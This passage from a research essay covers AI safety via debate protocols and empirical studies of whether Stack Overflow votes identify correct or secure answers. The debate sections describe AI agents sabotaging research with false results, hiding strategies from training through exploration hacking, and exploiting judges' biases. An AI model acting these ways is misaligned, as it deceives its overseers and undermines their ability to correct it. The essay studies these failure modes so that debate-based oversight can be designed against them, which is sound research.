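1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward if her answer fits Bob's estimate.
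2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into a few smaller ones that would settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how they depend on one another. If these imply that the earlier estimate was wrong in the direction Alice named, she gains points and Bob loses them. If it was wrong in the other direction, Bob gains.
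4. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and they repeat the process with more points at stake.
5. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim, and Alice and Bob win or lose points according to how far Bob's probability was from that verdict.

Suppose Alice divides the search for a factor of RSA-2048 into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains one. Bob knows that one range does, but not which. He can reject Alice's answer and still say that each of the ten claims is 90 percent likely to be true, because exactly one is false. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either. If she picks a range at random and says that 90 percent is too low, she gains 0.1 points the nine times out of ten that she is right and loses 0.9 the other time. Her average gain is zero, so the obfuscated argument gives her no advantage.

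Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can counter any dishonest Alice in this way with little more computation than she uses. But the computation required rises steeply with the number of smaller claims in each round, so each round can include only a few.

Bob is free to express doubt, so a dishonest Bob can cast a little doubt on every part of a sound argument. An honest Alice is therefore sure to win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts add up to only a small doubt about the whole. The paper measures stability with a number, ρ (rho). If each part has at most a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ percent chance of changing.

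If two thirds of studies find a drug effective, overturning that majority would require a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, to be wrong. Each favourable study would need a 25 percent chance of being wrong before the majority was certain to change, so ρ is 4. An argument with 100 steps that fails if any one of them fails has a ρ of 100. In such an argument, which could be a mathematical proof, a 1 percent doubt about each step could mean that one of them is certainly wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that AI systems could write such proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them, and use debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

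If Alice cannot find a stable argument, she loses even when her answer is right, so the protocol is safe but useless for that question. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in an earlier version's definition of stability. Bob still beats dishonest arguments only on average over many questions, not necessarily on each one, and his winning strategy depends on the strategy Alice has already chosen.

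### Rejecting arguments that are too sensitive

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removed both limits in October with a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones and says which are true. If Bob shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the smaller claims, Alice loses. Otherwise, he draws one of those claims at random for the next round. At the end, a human judges the last claim drawn.

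Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 published papers support an assumption. If a majority actually don't support it, at least 17 of her 66 claims must be false, so Bob has at least about a 26 percent chance of finding a false one by checking one at random. If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 support it, a single false claim would be enough to change the majority. If only one is false, a random check has a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. Bob can object to this second argument without reading any of the papers.

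The protocol resists obfuscation because Bob only needs to know how Alice's conclusion depends on her claims, not which of them are false. If some claims matter more than others, he draws those more often. The value of ρ again measures sensitivity, and in each round Bob has at least a 1 in ρ chance of continuing to follow a lie. With a ρ of 4 and three rounds, one debate catches a lie at least 1 time in 64. About 290 debates would catch it 99 percent of the time, whereas checking everything would mean examining 99 × 99 × 99 claims, or about 970,000. The much smaller figure of 23 bits for a million-step calculation depended on Bob knowing exactly where the mistake was.

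Li and colleagues proved that honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does. They also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on the same argument if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that debaters can ask what people would say but cannot use knowledge of how people decide. Further progress would therefore need some assumption about how human judgement works. Alice must still find an argument that is not too sensitive, and the human must be right about the last claim.

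### What must hold in practice

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, work out what else a developer would have to show before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

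- Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
- Debaters that play this well give wrong answers only rarely.
- The error rate stays low once the agent is in use, because training continues.
- The agent cannot cause unacceptable harm with the few errors that remain.

The first claim fails if a system avoids certain strategies during training so that training cannot reinforce them, which researchers call exploration hacking. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument that it wants to hide from people. Buhl and colleagues had ideas for detecting this but no reliable method. The second claim requires a protocol that resists obfuscated arguments, questions that have stable arguments, and good human judgement, which they expected to be one of the hardest parts to secure. They judged the overall argument "not strong with current techniques".

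They expect random mistakes by judges to average out during training, but systematic mistakes do not, because training rewards debaters who exploit them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses the term "judge hacking" for AI systems learning to exploit people's prior beliefs and biases. Narrowing a dispute could make this easier, because the debaters influence which claim the judge sees. A judge who is right about 99 claims in 100 could still be wrong in most debates if a dishonest debater can steer those debates to the one claim the judge gets wrong.

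Mathematical results support this worry. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) proves that a small number of wrong judgements can lead to a large error in what a system learns. It also identifies cases where an adversarial debate is not the best way to learn from a judge. Developers cannot rely on judges to notice when a debater is exploiting a bias, either. In an experiment in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges reported bias in 55 percent of the debates that the experimenters had manipulated and in 49 percent of the others.

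Buhl and colleagues propose testing human judges in fields such as mathematics, where researchers can find out who was right. People may make different mistakes in other fields, however. They also suggest letting debaters block claims that people are likely to misjudge. Irving and colleagues had considered choosing better judges, training them or taking a majority vote among several.

Debate may fail even when the judge is right about every final claim, because a debater can use a word in one sense in one part of an argument and in another sense elsewhere. A judge who sees only one part will miss the switch. Barnes and Christiano addressed this by saving a copy of the debater at each statement, so that the opponent could later ask the copy what it had meant. Prover-estimator debate has no such check, and Buhl and colleagues hoped future protocols would combine the two.

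### What question sites lack

In the debates that Irving and colleagues describe, a debater who cannot defend a disputed point loses, however good the rest of the case sounds. On a question site, nobody has to reply to criticism, and voters can reward an answer for its strong points while overlooking a fatal flaw.

Question sites also do not narrow the question to a part that a reader can check. Voters judge complete answers, so a reader who cannot follow a hundred lines of code gets little help unless a commenter happens to point out the line that matters. Mistakes can go unnoticed in long answers even when their authors mean well, and an expert who suspects a mistake may need an hour to find it, for little reward.

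Question-and-answer sites and debate both assume that the people judging lean towards the truth, and that their mistakes do not follow a pattern that answerers can learn to exploit. Repeating a debate does not help if the judge makes the same mistake every time, just as adding voters does not help on a question that most of them get wrong in the same way. Debate makes the judge's task easier by reducing it to a single small claim, but a trained debater may have picked that claim because the judge was likely to get it wrong, whereas voters on a site mostly see whatever answers people chose to post.

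## Do votes pick out correct answers?

To test whether Stack Overflow voters tend to prefer correct answers, researchers need a measure of correctness that does not depend on the opinions of the site's users.

Votes and acceptance mostly agree. *ColdRoute* (2018) compared the two on several Stack Exchange sites and found that about 70 percent of accepted answers also had the highest score for their question, and about 95 percent were among the top three. *Do Subjectivity and Objectivity Always Agree?* (2023) reports closer agreement on Stack Overflow, where about 82 percent of accepted answers had the top score. But this agreement is weak evidence that either votes or acceptance picks out correct answers, because voters can see which answer the asker accepted, many questions have only one or two answers, and askers and voters can make the same mistake.

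Researchers have therefore looked for defects they could identify by examining the code themselves. Many chose security flaws because experts have written clear rules about what safe code must avoid.

### Secure and insecure answers

In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (2019), Chen, Fischer and colleagues studied answers about security in the programming language Java. Fischer and other colleagues had earlier found insecure code from Stack Overflow in 196,403 Android apps. Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether developers who are not security experts could avoid such code by relying on votes, acceptance or reputation.

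They used software to pick out 25,855 pieces of code that probably used Java's security functions. This was too many to read, so they read only the 8,690 pieces that appeared on the site at least twice in nearly the same form. They classed a piece as insecure if it broke any rule on a list taken from earlier security research. One rule forbids DES, an outdated encryption method, and another forbids writing a secret key into the program itself, as one answerer did with the key "12345678". Code that used a security function without breaking any rule counted as secure.

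By this standard, 785 answers were secure and 644, or 45 percent, contained at least one insecure piece of code. The rate depended heavily on the task. Of the 505 answers about encrypted connections to a server, 70 percent were insecure, compared with 6 percent of the answers about public-key encryption.

| | Secure answers | Insecure answers |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 785 | 644 |
| Share that askers accepted | 38% | 37% |
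| Average score | 5 | 14 |
| Average reputation of the answerer | 18,654 | 14,678 |
| Average number of comments | 2 | 3 |
| Average views of the page | 18,713 | 36,580 |

Accepted answers were about as likely to be insecure as the rest. Askers had accepted 536 of the 1,429 answers, and 239 of these, or 45 percent, were insecure. Of the 893 answers they had not accepted, 405 were insecure, also 45 percent. A developer who picked one of the sampled answers at random would have had a 54.9 percent chance of getting secure code, or 55.4 percent if they picked only from accepted answers. The sample is too small to rule out a true difference of about five percentage points, but large enough to rule out the big advantage that a developer might expect from a green tick.

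Insecure answers had an average score of 14 and secure ones 5, but a few very popular answers can raise an average a lot. Suppose five insecure answers have scores of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 62, and five secure ones have scores of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The averages are again 14 and 5, yet the typical secure answer has the higher score. Chen and colleagues also ran a test that compares the two groups by rank instead of by average. The p-value was 0.97, so they had no evidence that insecure answers typically outscored secure ones. The data therefore support the claim that scores did not help readers find secure code, but not the stronger claim that voters preferred insecure code.

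Reputation was slightly more useful. People who gave secure answers had more of it on average, but the difference, though statistically significant, was small. If one secure and one insecure answer were drawn at random, the person who wrote the secure answer would have the higher reputation only about 53 or 54 times in 100.

Chen and colleagues give two counts of insecure answers by "trusted users", who have at least 20,000 reputation points. The count is 26 of 72 answers (36 percent) in their introduction and 71 of 208 (34 percent) in their detailed findings. On the larger count, 47 percent of everyone else's answers were insecure, so copying code from a trusted user would have been safer but still risky. Chen and colleagues suggest that many trusted users earned their points for knowledge of other subjects. One user with 27,700 points gave two askers almost identical encryption code, each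 in the mode the asker had requested, without mentioning that one of the modes was unsafe.

### Limits of the comparison

Chen and colleagues sampled only answers with duplicated code. They found that people viewed these answers more than the ones left out, which helps a study of what developers are likely to copy. But near-identical answers are not independent evidence. One group contained 32 versions of the same insecure solution, so the sample has fewer than 1,429 separate cases, even though it has 1,429 answers. It also excludes flaws that appear only once on the site, and voters may treat those differently.

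Age could also distort the scores, because older answers have had longer to collect votes. *Promotion of Answer Value Measurement with Domain Effects in Community Question Answering* (2019) found that the highest upvote counts rose with the number of weeks answers had been online. Insecure answers in Chen and colleagues' sample were slightly older than secure ones. Some had become insecure only after people voted for them. Most of the 17 insecure answers from 2008 and 2009 relied on methods that researchers did not show to be broken until 2011 or 2012.

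This can explain only part of the result. The difference in age was very small, and in every year from 2008 to 2017, at least 41 percent of the sampled answers were insecure. Answers that used MD5, a broken method for computing a short fingerprint of data, peaked in 2014, two years after the Flame malware had exploited its weakness. In *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) estimated that 58 percent of the obsolete answers they studied were probably already obsolete when they were posted. Users updated only about a fifth of the answers that someone had noticed were obsolete.

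Another problem is that Chen and colleagues pooled answers to different questions. If every answer to a question is insecure, the asker's choice doesn't show whether they would have recognised a secure one. The pooled figures show how much a reader can rely on the tick, but not how well people choose between a good and a bad answer.

Askers may also have wanted something other than security. In the group of 32 near-identical answers, the askers' programs were usually refusing to connect to a server because they could not verify its certificate, which a server presents to prove its identity before an encrypted connection opens. The proposed code made the program accept every certificate, which removed the error but also the protection against an attacker who pretends to be the server. A proper solution takes more code and requires the programmer to obtain or set up a valid certificate.

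Askers accepted 13 of these 32 answers. Only one answer included a warning against using the code in a finished product, and six others had comments about the danger. The other 25 had no warning. An asker who accepted one of those 25 was right that it solved the problem they had described, but could not have learned from the page that it created another.

### Repeating the research with newer data

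Users can edit answers years after posting them, so the results might have changed since 2019. Jallow and Bugiel (2025), in *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, reviewed 42 studies of code on the site and repeated six of them with data from 2022 or 2023. Four of the six gave substantially different results, while the findings of the other two, on encryption code in Java, still held. Chen and colleagues' study was among the 42 but was not one of the six repeated.

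The four changed in different directions. For Python, the share of questions with at least one insecure answer fell from 18 to 5 percent. For JavaScript, the average number of rule violations per piece of code rose from 12 to 29, although most of these concerned style. For C and C++, the original researchers had found that revisions often improved flawed code, and that 42 percent of the pieces with three or more revisions had improved. Jallow and Bugiel found that only 7 percent of such pieces had improved. They used a newer version of the software that detects flaws, so better detection may account for some of the change.

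Two of the four also compared the site's signals with security, and neither overturned what Chen and colleagues had found. One, on C, C++ and Android code, had reported insecure code in 1.7 percent of accepted answers and 2.0 percent of the others. With newer data, the figures were 7.7 and 6.6 percent. These rates are unreliable, because when Jallow and Bugiel manually checked answers that the detection tool had flagged, only 11 percent were insecure. The Python study had found no significant link between users' reputation and whether they posted insecure code, and Jallow and Bugiel again found none.

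The two Java studies, both by Fischer and his colleagues, are the closest to Chen and colleagues' subject. Jallow and Bugiel could not obtain the original classifier to label new answers, so they checked whether anyone had repaired the old code. Of the 2,370 pieces of code they traced from the earlier study, 687 had been insecure in March 2016, according to the extended version of *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (2025). By September 2023, users had fixed nine of those 687, or 1.3 percent. In the later study's set of 16,343 pieces, only eight labels would have changed over five years.

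These results held only in that insecure code stayed insecure. Users had added 24,767 answers on related topics since the earlier study, and nobody knows how many of them are safe. The overall rate of insecure code is also uncertain because it depends on how researchers choose their sample. In the two datasets, 29 percent and 66 percent of answers were insecure, while Chen and colleagues found 45 percent. The comparison between accepted and other answers is more reliable because both were sampled the same way.

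### Code that works until something goes wrong

Security is a specialised subject, and voters might do better with ordinary programming mistakes. Zhang, Upadhyaya and colleagues tested this in *Are code examples on an online Q&A forum reliable?* (2018), which looked at the misuse of APIs, the sets of ready-made functions that programmers call instead of writing their own. A typical misuse is to open a file and never close it, or to leave out the code that handles a missing file. The program works when a developer tries it, but may later crash or run out of memory.

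To find such mistakes without reading every answer, they built a tool that learned the usual ways of calling Java functions from more than 380,000 software projects. They confirmed 180 of these patterns against official documentation. When they ran the tool on 217,818 posts, it flagged 31 percent for code that departed from the confirmed patterns.

A departure from the usual pattern is not always a mistake, because an answerer may leave out error handling to keep an example short. Two of the researchers therefore read 400 flagged posts and judged that 289 could harm a program if a developer copied the code unchanged. If those 400 were typical, the rate of potentially harmful code is closer to 22 percent than 31 percent.

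Zhang and colleagues concluded that accepted and highly voted posts were not necessarily more reliable than others. In a related analysis by members of the same team, misuse appeared in 51 percent of the posts that users had accepted or endorsed and in 50 percent of the rest. Votes were no better a guide to these mistakes than to security flaws, even though ordinary programmers are more likely to notice an unclosed file than a weak encryption mode.

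### Choosing between answers to the same question

The studies of flawed code are one-sided because each covered only one kind of defect. An answer can also be wrong because it misunderstands the question or its code does not run. A reader who judges the whole answer may agree with the asker more often.

In *Gender Disparities in Stack Overflow's Community-Based Question Answering*, Amendola, Rulli and colleagues (2026) compared rival answers to the same question, which avoided the pooling problem. To test whether askers favoured answers by men, they needed a measure of quality that did not come from the askers. They found no meaningful bias towards men. Their data also show how often askers chose the answer that outsiders thought best.

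People with jobs in information technology read questions with two answers each. They saw only the text, without names, votes or reputation. Ten people judged each pair and said how confident they were, and the answer with the most confidence behind it won. On the 184 questions left after careless raters were removed, the winner was also the accepted answer 66 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from choosing at random.

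This is the best evidence in favour of the site's users, but it has more than one possible interpretation. Askers may pick the better answer about two times in three, whatever the question. Or one answer may be clearly better for a third of the questions, and askers always pick it, while for the rest the two answers are about equally good and askers pick at random. That would also give about 66 percent. The raters often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.30 on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement, which suggests that many of the choices were close.

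The raters were also an imperfect standard. They read short answers and chose the better one, and may have missed security flaws, as voters do. To screen out careless raters, Amendola and colleagues used test questions on which the asker and all the study's AI models had agreed. This may have favored raters whose tastes resembled the askers'.

To cover more questions, the researchers had five AI models rank the answers to up to 24,496 questions. They shuffled the order of the answers and discarded questions on which a model's first choice was too inconsistent. They also tested the models against the human raters.

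| Model | Agreed with the human raters | Agreed with the asker |
|---|---|---|
| MonoT5 | 54% | 49% |
| RankZephyr | 59% | 55% |
| RankVicuna | 62% | 56% |
| Mistral-7B | 68% | 62% |
| Llama-3-8B | 76% | 68% |

Questions had 2.2 answers on average, so choosing at random would match the asker's choice slightly less than half the time. MonoT5 barely beat that. Without exception, models that agreed more with human raters also agreed more with askers. This could be because askers and raters both respond to real differences in quality, or because they merely share a taste for certain kinds of answer. Stack Overflow may also have been in the models' training data, which would make them more likely to agree with its askers. All five models are small and far behind current systems, so a newer one might give a better estimate of how often askers miss the best answer.

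Askers may prefer longer answers. The accepted answer was the longest 63 percent of the time, and accepted answers averaged 1,160 characters, against 754 for the others. Always picking the longest answer would have predicted the asker's choice about as well as Mistral-7B did. Longer answers may be better, since they have room for an explanation and for exceptions, but a reader who cannot check an answer may also take its length as a sign of care. Reputation predicted the asker's choice less well than length did, as the accepted answer came from the user with the highest reputation 56 percent of the time.

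### When a wrong answer reads well

When people write the answers, thorough ones tend to be more accurate, because someone who does not understand a problem will struggle to explain it at length. ChatGPT weakened this connection in late 2022 by making it easy to produce a long, orderly answer to any question. Stack Overflow soon banned answers generated with it.

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Kou and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT 517 questions from Stack Overflow and checked its answers sentence by sentence. They found incorrect information in 52 percent of the answers and judged 77 percent to be wordy. They used the free version of ChatGPT at the time, which ran on GPT-3.5, so the error rate is now mainly of historical interest. How people responded to the errors is more relevant to debate.

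Kabir and colleagues also asked 12 programmers to compare ChatGPT's answers with human answers from Stack Overflow. The programmers generally preferred the human answers and rated them as more correct. They preferred ChatGPT's answer in 35 percent of all comparisons, including those in which it was correct. They overlooked incorrect information in ChatGPT's answers 39 percent of the time.

When asked why they had preferred a wrong answer, participants said that it was comprehensive and well expressed. Some also liked ChatGPT's politeness. The twelve participants were too few for a precise estimate, and they were not voters on the site. But they had programming experience and were comparing two answers side by side, so they were better placed to spot errors than a hurried reader who finds only one answer. They noticed most of the errors but missed many others because the answers were well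 written.

### What voters notice and what they miss

The evidence fits the explanation that users reward what they can observe. An asker can run the code and see within minutes whether the error message has gone. Readers can see whether an answer addresses the question and includes an explanation and usable code. They are much less likely to notice a flaw that causes harm only later, under unusual conditions or when someone attacks the program.

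The largest group of near-identical secure answers in Chen and colleagues' sample consisted of 65 answers to people who could not get an Android app to log in to Facebook. The code was safe and relevant, but in most cases it did not fix the asker's problem, and askers accepted only 28 percent of the answers. In another group, of insecure answers that made programs trust every certificate, askers accepted 41 percent. Both figures make sense if askers accept answers that solve their immediate problem.

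A flaw's visibility therefore matters more than its seriousness, and adding voters will not expose a flaw that none of them can see.

Experts can make a hidden flaw visible by pointing it out, and many users try. Jallow and Bugiel used software to classify comments and found that about 8 percent of all comments on the site were classified as relevant to security. Of the 3.1 million posts with such comments, only 98,139, or 3 percent, also received an edit with a note that mentioned security. The true share of corrected posts is probably higher, because most editors leave no note and the software is prone to false alarms. Corrections can also take years. In one discussion from 2011, an asker accepted an answer that used DES. Several users later explained in comments why it was unsafe, but a secure answer appeared only in 2013.

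Almost all this research is about code, much of it in Java. Votes may track correctness better in mathematics, where a skilled reader can check every line of a proof, and worse in health, where people who follow bad advice may recover anyway.

If these findings carry over to debate, judges should be fairly good at recognising an answer that visibly works, but close to chance at spotting hidden flaws unless an opponent can demonstrate them in a way the judge can check. When no opponent can do this, rewarding debaters for winning should make answers more thorough and better written, whether or not they are correct.

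## What answerers do to earn votes and reputation

Stack Overflow gives far more points for some kinds of work than for others, which affects the questions people choose to answer and whether they correct each other's mistakes.

### The race to answer

According to *Building reputation in StackOverflow*, users of the site could gain reputation quickly by answering promptly, being the first to answer and choosing subjects with few experts. Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2012) found in *Discovering Value From Community Activity On Focused Question Answering Sites* that answerers' reputation was linked to how quickly they answered, and that people who answered the same question tended to have similar reputations.

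Askers tend to get a solution quickly or not at all. Zhou, Wang and colleagues report in *Bounties on Technical Q&A Sites* that the median wait on Stack Overflow was less than an hour, but about 8 million questions, or 47 percent, had no accepted answer. A question still unsolved after two days attracts hardly any more readers. Jain and colleagues' model predicts that answerers will race to reply when one fact gives the asker most of what they need. A programmer usually wants one solution that works, so someone who waits to write a fuller answer may find that the asker has gone.

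How fast an answer comes depends heavily on who gives it. In *Understanding the Factors for Fast Answers in Technical Q&A Websites*, Wang, Chen and Hassan examined about 144,000 questions from Stack Overflow and three other Stack Exchange sites, on mathematics, the Ubuntu operating system and general computing. Their statistical model included 46 factors, such as the length of the question, the popularity of its subject and the asker's past success in getting answers. After controlling for factors that a site cannot change, they found that the best predictor of speed was how quickly the answerer had answered earlier questions.

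Frequent answerers were faster than occasional ones, but they tended to pick short questions, which Wang and colleagues treat as easier. Occasional answerers often took questions that the frequent ones could not answer. Those questions had scores in a similar range, so they mattered to readers about as much. When the researchers shared their findings with Stack Overflow's developers, the developers agreed that frequent answerers take easier questions but had no solution yet, according to *What factors affects the speed of receiving accepted answers on Q&A websites?*, a page by the researchers' laboratory, SAIL.

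The points system makes it sensible to answer easy questions. An upvote on an answer earns 10 points however long the answer took to write. Someone who writes six easy answers in an hour and gets one upvote on each earns 60 points. To earn as much from an hour spent on one hard question, they need six upvotes on a single answer, which fewer readers can follow.

### Active users and highly ranked answers

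If points mainly reward activity, the users with the most points may not be the ones who give the best answers. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2014), in *Sparrows and Owls*, tried to separate the two groups. They called anyone with at least 10 answers on a subject a sparrow. Owls were users who did well on a new measure, Mean Expertise Contribution, or MEC, which ignores how much a user posts:

MEC = the average, over all the questions a user answered, of (1 ÷ the answer's rank by votes) × (number of answers to that question ÷ average number of answers per question)

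The first part of the measure rewards a high rank, and the second gives more weight to questions with many answers, which Yang and colleagues took to be harder. They applied the measure to the programming language C#, then the most discussed subject on Stack Overflow, where questions had 2.27 answers on average. A single answer could earn the following values.

| Answer's rank | Calculation | Value |
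|---|---|---|
| The only answer | 1 × 1 ÷ 2.27 | 0.44 |
| First of two | 1 × 2 ÷ 2.27 | 0.88 |
| First of three | 1 × 3 ÷ 2.27 | 1.32 |
| Third of ten | 1/3 × 10 ÷ 2.27 | 1.47 |

An owl is a user whose average is at least 1. Of the 117,113 people who had answered a C# question by September 2013, 11,910 (about 10 percent) were owls and around 15,000 were sparrows. A user could be both. The most active 13 percent of users wrote 87 percent of the answers.

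Among the top tenth of sparrows by number of answers, only 9.9 percent were also owls, about the same share as among all C# answerers. Among the top tenth by reputation, 21.9 percent were. High reputation was therefore a better sign that a sparrow was also an owl than a large number of answers, but most high-reputation sparrows were not owls.

Other research suggests that reputation is a loose measure of expertise. Posnett, Warburg and colleagues concluded in *Mining Stack Exchange* that reputation mainly reflects how many questions a user answers. *Is reputation on Stack Overflow always a good indicator for users' expertise?* found that of 93,053 users with at least 1,000 points, 13.8 percent had earned most of their points by asking questions. Most of these users' answers earned few points or none, and a small share of very popular answers accounted for much of their total.

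Owls chose questions that more people viewed and that took longer to get an accepted answer, while sparrows answered many easier ones. Among the questions both groups answered, the owls' answers ranked higher on 69,000 and the sparrows' on 18,000, according to the researchers' project page, TU Delft's *Crowdsourcing Knowledge Acceleration in the Case of Collaborative QA Systems*.

That comparison is partly circular, because Yang and colleagues chose the owls for their high-ranking answers and then used many of the same rankings to compare them with sparrows. Luck also helps people with few answers. Someone who posted once and came first of three is an owl, while one good result barely changes the average of a sparrow with 500 answers. It would be fairer to identify owls by their early answers and compare the two groups on later ones. The measure also undervalues an expert who gives the only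 answer to an obscure question, because that answer counts for just 0.44. And since all the rankings come from votes, MEC can only identify people whose answers voters like.

Over time, sparrows became more active on average, while owls posted fewer answers. Yang and colleagues took this as a sign that points and badges are better at retaining sparrows than owls. But their definition of a sparrow may explain part of the difference, because it requires at least 10 answers and so excludes users who give up early.

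### Badges and bounties

Stack Overflow also awards badges for reaching set goals and shows them on users' profiles. The Electorate badge, for example, goes to users who have voted on 600 questions. Earlier researchers found that users voted on more questions as they approached this badge and then slowed down, and concluded that badges steer people's effort.

Hoernle, Kehne and colleagues showed in *The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites* (2020) that much of this pattern can appear even if nobody cares about the badge. If users vote a lot on some days and not at all on others, each will earn the badge on a day when they vote, because the 600th vote triggers it. When researchers line up everyone's records by that day and average them, they will see a peak there even though nobody changed their habits.

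Hoernle and colleagues fitted a model that allowed the badge's effect to differ among 6,916 winners. About 20 percent voted much more before they earned the badge, and most of them almost stopped voting afterwards. More than 40 percent did not respond to the badge at all. When the researchers surveyed 70 active users, only 24 percent named badges as a motive.

Even so, people who chase badges may work less carefully. The earlier researchers noticed that users' votes on questions were more positive before they earned the Electorate badge than after it, which suggests that some were voting to reach the total. *An Empirical Study of Java Code Improvements* (2025) describes a similar finding from a study of 2.4 million answers. Users made more edits on days when they earned badges, and other users were more likely to reverse those edits, often because of unwanted formatting or incorrect changes.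 The increase could be another phantom effect, since users can only earn an editing badge on a day when they edit. The reversals are harder to explain that way, although people may make more mistakes whenever they edit a lot.

Bounties offer extra points for answering hard questions. Anyone can offer one once a question is two days old, and the site then features the question for up to seven days. Zhou and colleagues examined about 79,000 questions with bounties from 2011 to 2017. Askers got a solution to 65.5 percent of them, compared with 48.9 percent of questions without a bounty. Among questions that had gone 100 days without a solution, about 55 percent got one after someone offered a bounty, compared with 1.7 percent of those without a bounty.

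The bounties probably caused only part of this difference. A person who offers points for an answer still wants one and is likely to return to choose it. Many people who asked an ordinary question months ago have left the site and will never accept an answer, however good. Zhou and colleagues also counted a bounty question as solved if the person who offered the bounty awarded it to an answer. The site deducts the points when the person makes the offer and never refunds them, so the person loses nothing by awarding them to a mediocre answer.

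Questions with larger bounties were more likely to get a solution (about 63 percent of those with a 50-point bounty and 88 percent of those with a 500-point bounty), but they did not get answers faster. In Jain and colleagues' model, the size of the prize does not affect timing, because a bigger prize raises the value of answering now and of answering later in the same proportion. Another possible reason is that people offer larger bounties for harder questions.

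### Longer answers and better answers

These studies show what people do for points, but not whether the resulting answers were correct. An experiment on Google Answers, a site where askers paid for answers, came closer by measuring answer quality. For *Knowledge Market Design* (2008), Chen, Ho and Kim posted real questions from the Internet Public Library there at different prices. Higher prices brought significantly longer answers but not better ones. The researchers set the prices themselves, which avoids the problem that askers may pay more for harder questions.

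On Google Answers, answerers with higher reputations gave significantly better answers. Reputation may have been a better guide to quality there than it is on Stack Overflow, where about a third of the security answers that Chen, Fischer and colleagues sampled from trusted users were insecure.

Some users also cheat by forming voting rings, whose members repeatedly upvote each other's posts, as Mazloomzadeh and colleagues describe in their study of reputation gaming. The extra votes make scores less reliable for readers even if the answers stay the same.

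The rewards seem to affect which questions people answer more clearly than whether the answers are right. They mainly hurt askers with long or unusual questions, who wait longer or get no answer. The evidence that the rewards make answers worse is weaker. Sparrows' answers rank lower than owls', but a lower-ranked answer may still be correct. However, a hasty wrong answer can do lasting harm if its early votes keep a better answer from rising above it.

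### Do rivals correct each other?

A user who finds a mistake in someone else's answer has several ways to respond, but most of them pay badly.

| Response to a mistake | Effect on the critic's reputation |
|---|---|
| Post a better answer | 10 points for each upvote and 15 if the asker accepts it |
| Suggest an edit | 2 points if the site accepts it |
| Write a comment | None |
| Downvote the answer | A loss of points |

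A critic who wants points therefore has more reason to write a rival answer than to criticize the wrong one. A new answer helps readers who get that far down the page, but it may not tell them what is wrong with the one above. Comments are the natural place to explain the error. But users can upvote a comment and cannot downvote it, as Shanto and colleagues (2026) explain in *RAG-Reflect*, so they have no simple way to mark a mistaken criticism.

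Some experts cannot comment on other people's posts on Stack Overflow because they have too little reputation. In *Are Comments on Stack Overflow Well Organized for Easy Retrieval by Developers?* (2021), Zhang, Wang and colleagues note that this required at least 50 points, and only 11.7 percent of users had that many. In their data, from September 2017, half of the site's 22.7 million answers had no comments.

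Comments often lead to changes while an answer is new. *SOTorrent* (2018), which reconstructed the history of posts on the site, found that 78 percent of edits came on the day of posting and that authors made 87 percent of them. The researchers read 50 posts that had a comment just before or after an edit, and the two were clearly related in 34. Many of these comments asked for help rather than offering criticism from a rival. Of 25 comments that came shortly before an edit, 14 were clarifying questions. In one typical case, an answerer made three edits within 35 minutes while replying to the asker.

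Criticism that arrives later has less effect, because the author may no longer be paying attention and the answer keeps its votes whether or not anyone fixes it. *Analyzing Comment-Induced Updates on Stack Overflow* (2019) found that many answers stay the same even after comments that call for an update. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that only about one in five answers known to be obsolete were fixed.

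*Reading Answers on Stack Overflow* (2021), a review on It Will Never Work in Theory of a study of comments, reports that inexperienced users tend to raise limitations and concerns, while experienced users tend to add to the answer. The people best able to find a subtle flaw may therefore not be the ones who usually write the criticism.

Other users can edit an answer if its author does not, but their changes do not always improve it. *An Empirical Study of Java Code Improvements* cites a comparison of the first and latest versions of 94,994 edited answers about Python. The researchers looked at qualities such as security, readability and whether the code was usable, and found that edits had both benefits and drawbacks.

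### How the site hides comments

Readers can learn from a criticism that the answer's author ignored, provided they see it. In 2017, Stack Overflow showed at most five comments under an answer and put the rest behind a link. It ranked comments by upvotes, with older comments first in a tie. Google did not index the hidden comments, so they did not appear in its search results.

Upvotes did little to sort the comments, because about 87 percent of comments had none. Among the 1.3 million answers with hidden comments, 97.3 percent had a hidden comment with the same number of upvotes as a visible one. The site broke these ties by showing the older comment. It may therefore immediately hide a comment that points out a problem years after the answer appeared, and few people will then see the comment and upvote it.

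The comments the site hid were about as useful as the ones it displayed. Zhang and colleagues read 384 of each and judged 73 percent of the hidden comments and 75 percent of the visible ones informative. Only some of the informative comments were criticisms; others were alternative solutions, extra explanations or questions about the answer. An earlier version of the study, *Does the hiding mechanism for Stack Overflow comments work well?* (2019), describes a user's warning that an answer relied on an outdated Android function. The site hid the warning, and none of the visible comments mentioned the problem.

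The affected answers were also among the most popular. They made up less than 6 percent of all answers but appeared on pages that accounted for about 30 percent of views. A popular answer attracts more people who might notice a flaw, but also more comments, which can hide a warning.

Hiding the shortest comments instead of the newest would probably leave more useful ones visible. In a sample of 384 answers where a short visible comment and a longer hidden one had equal upvotes, about 51 percent of the short comments were praise or irrelevant remarks, compared with 16 percent of the longer ones.

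### Criticism in front of a judge

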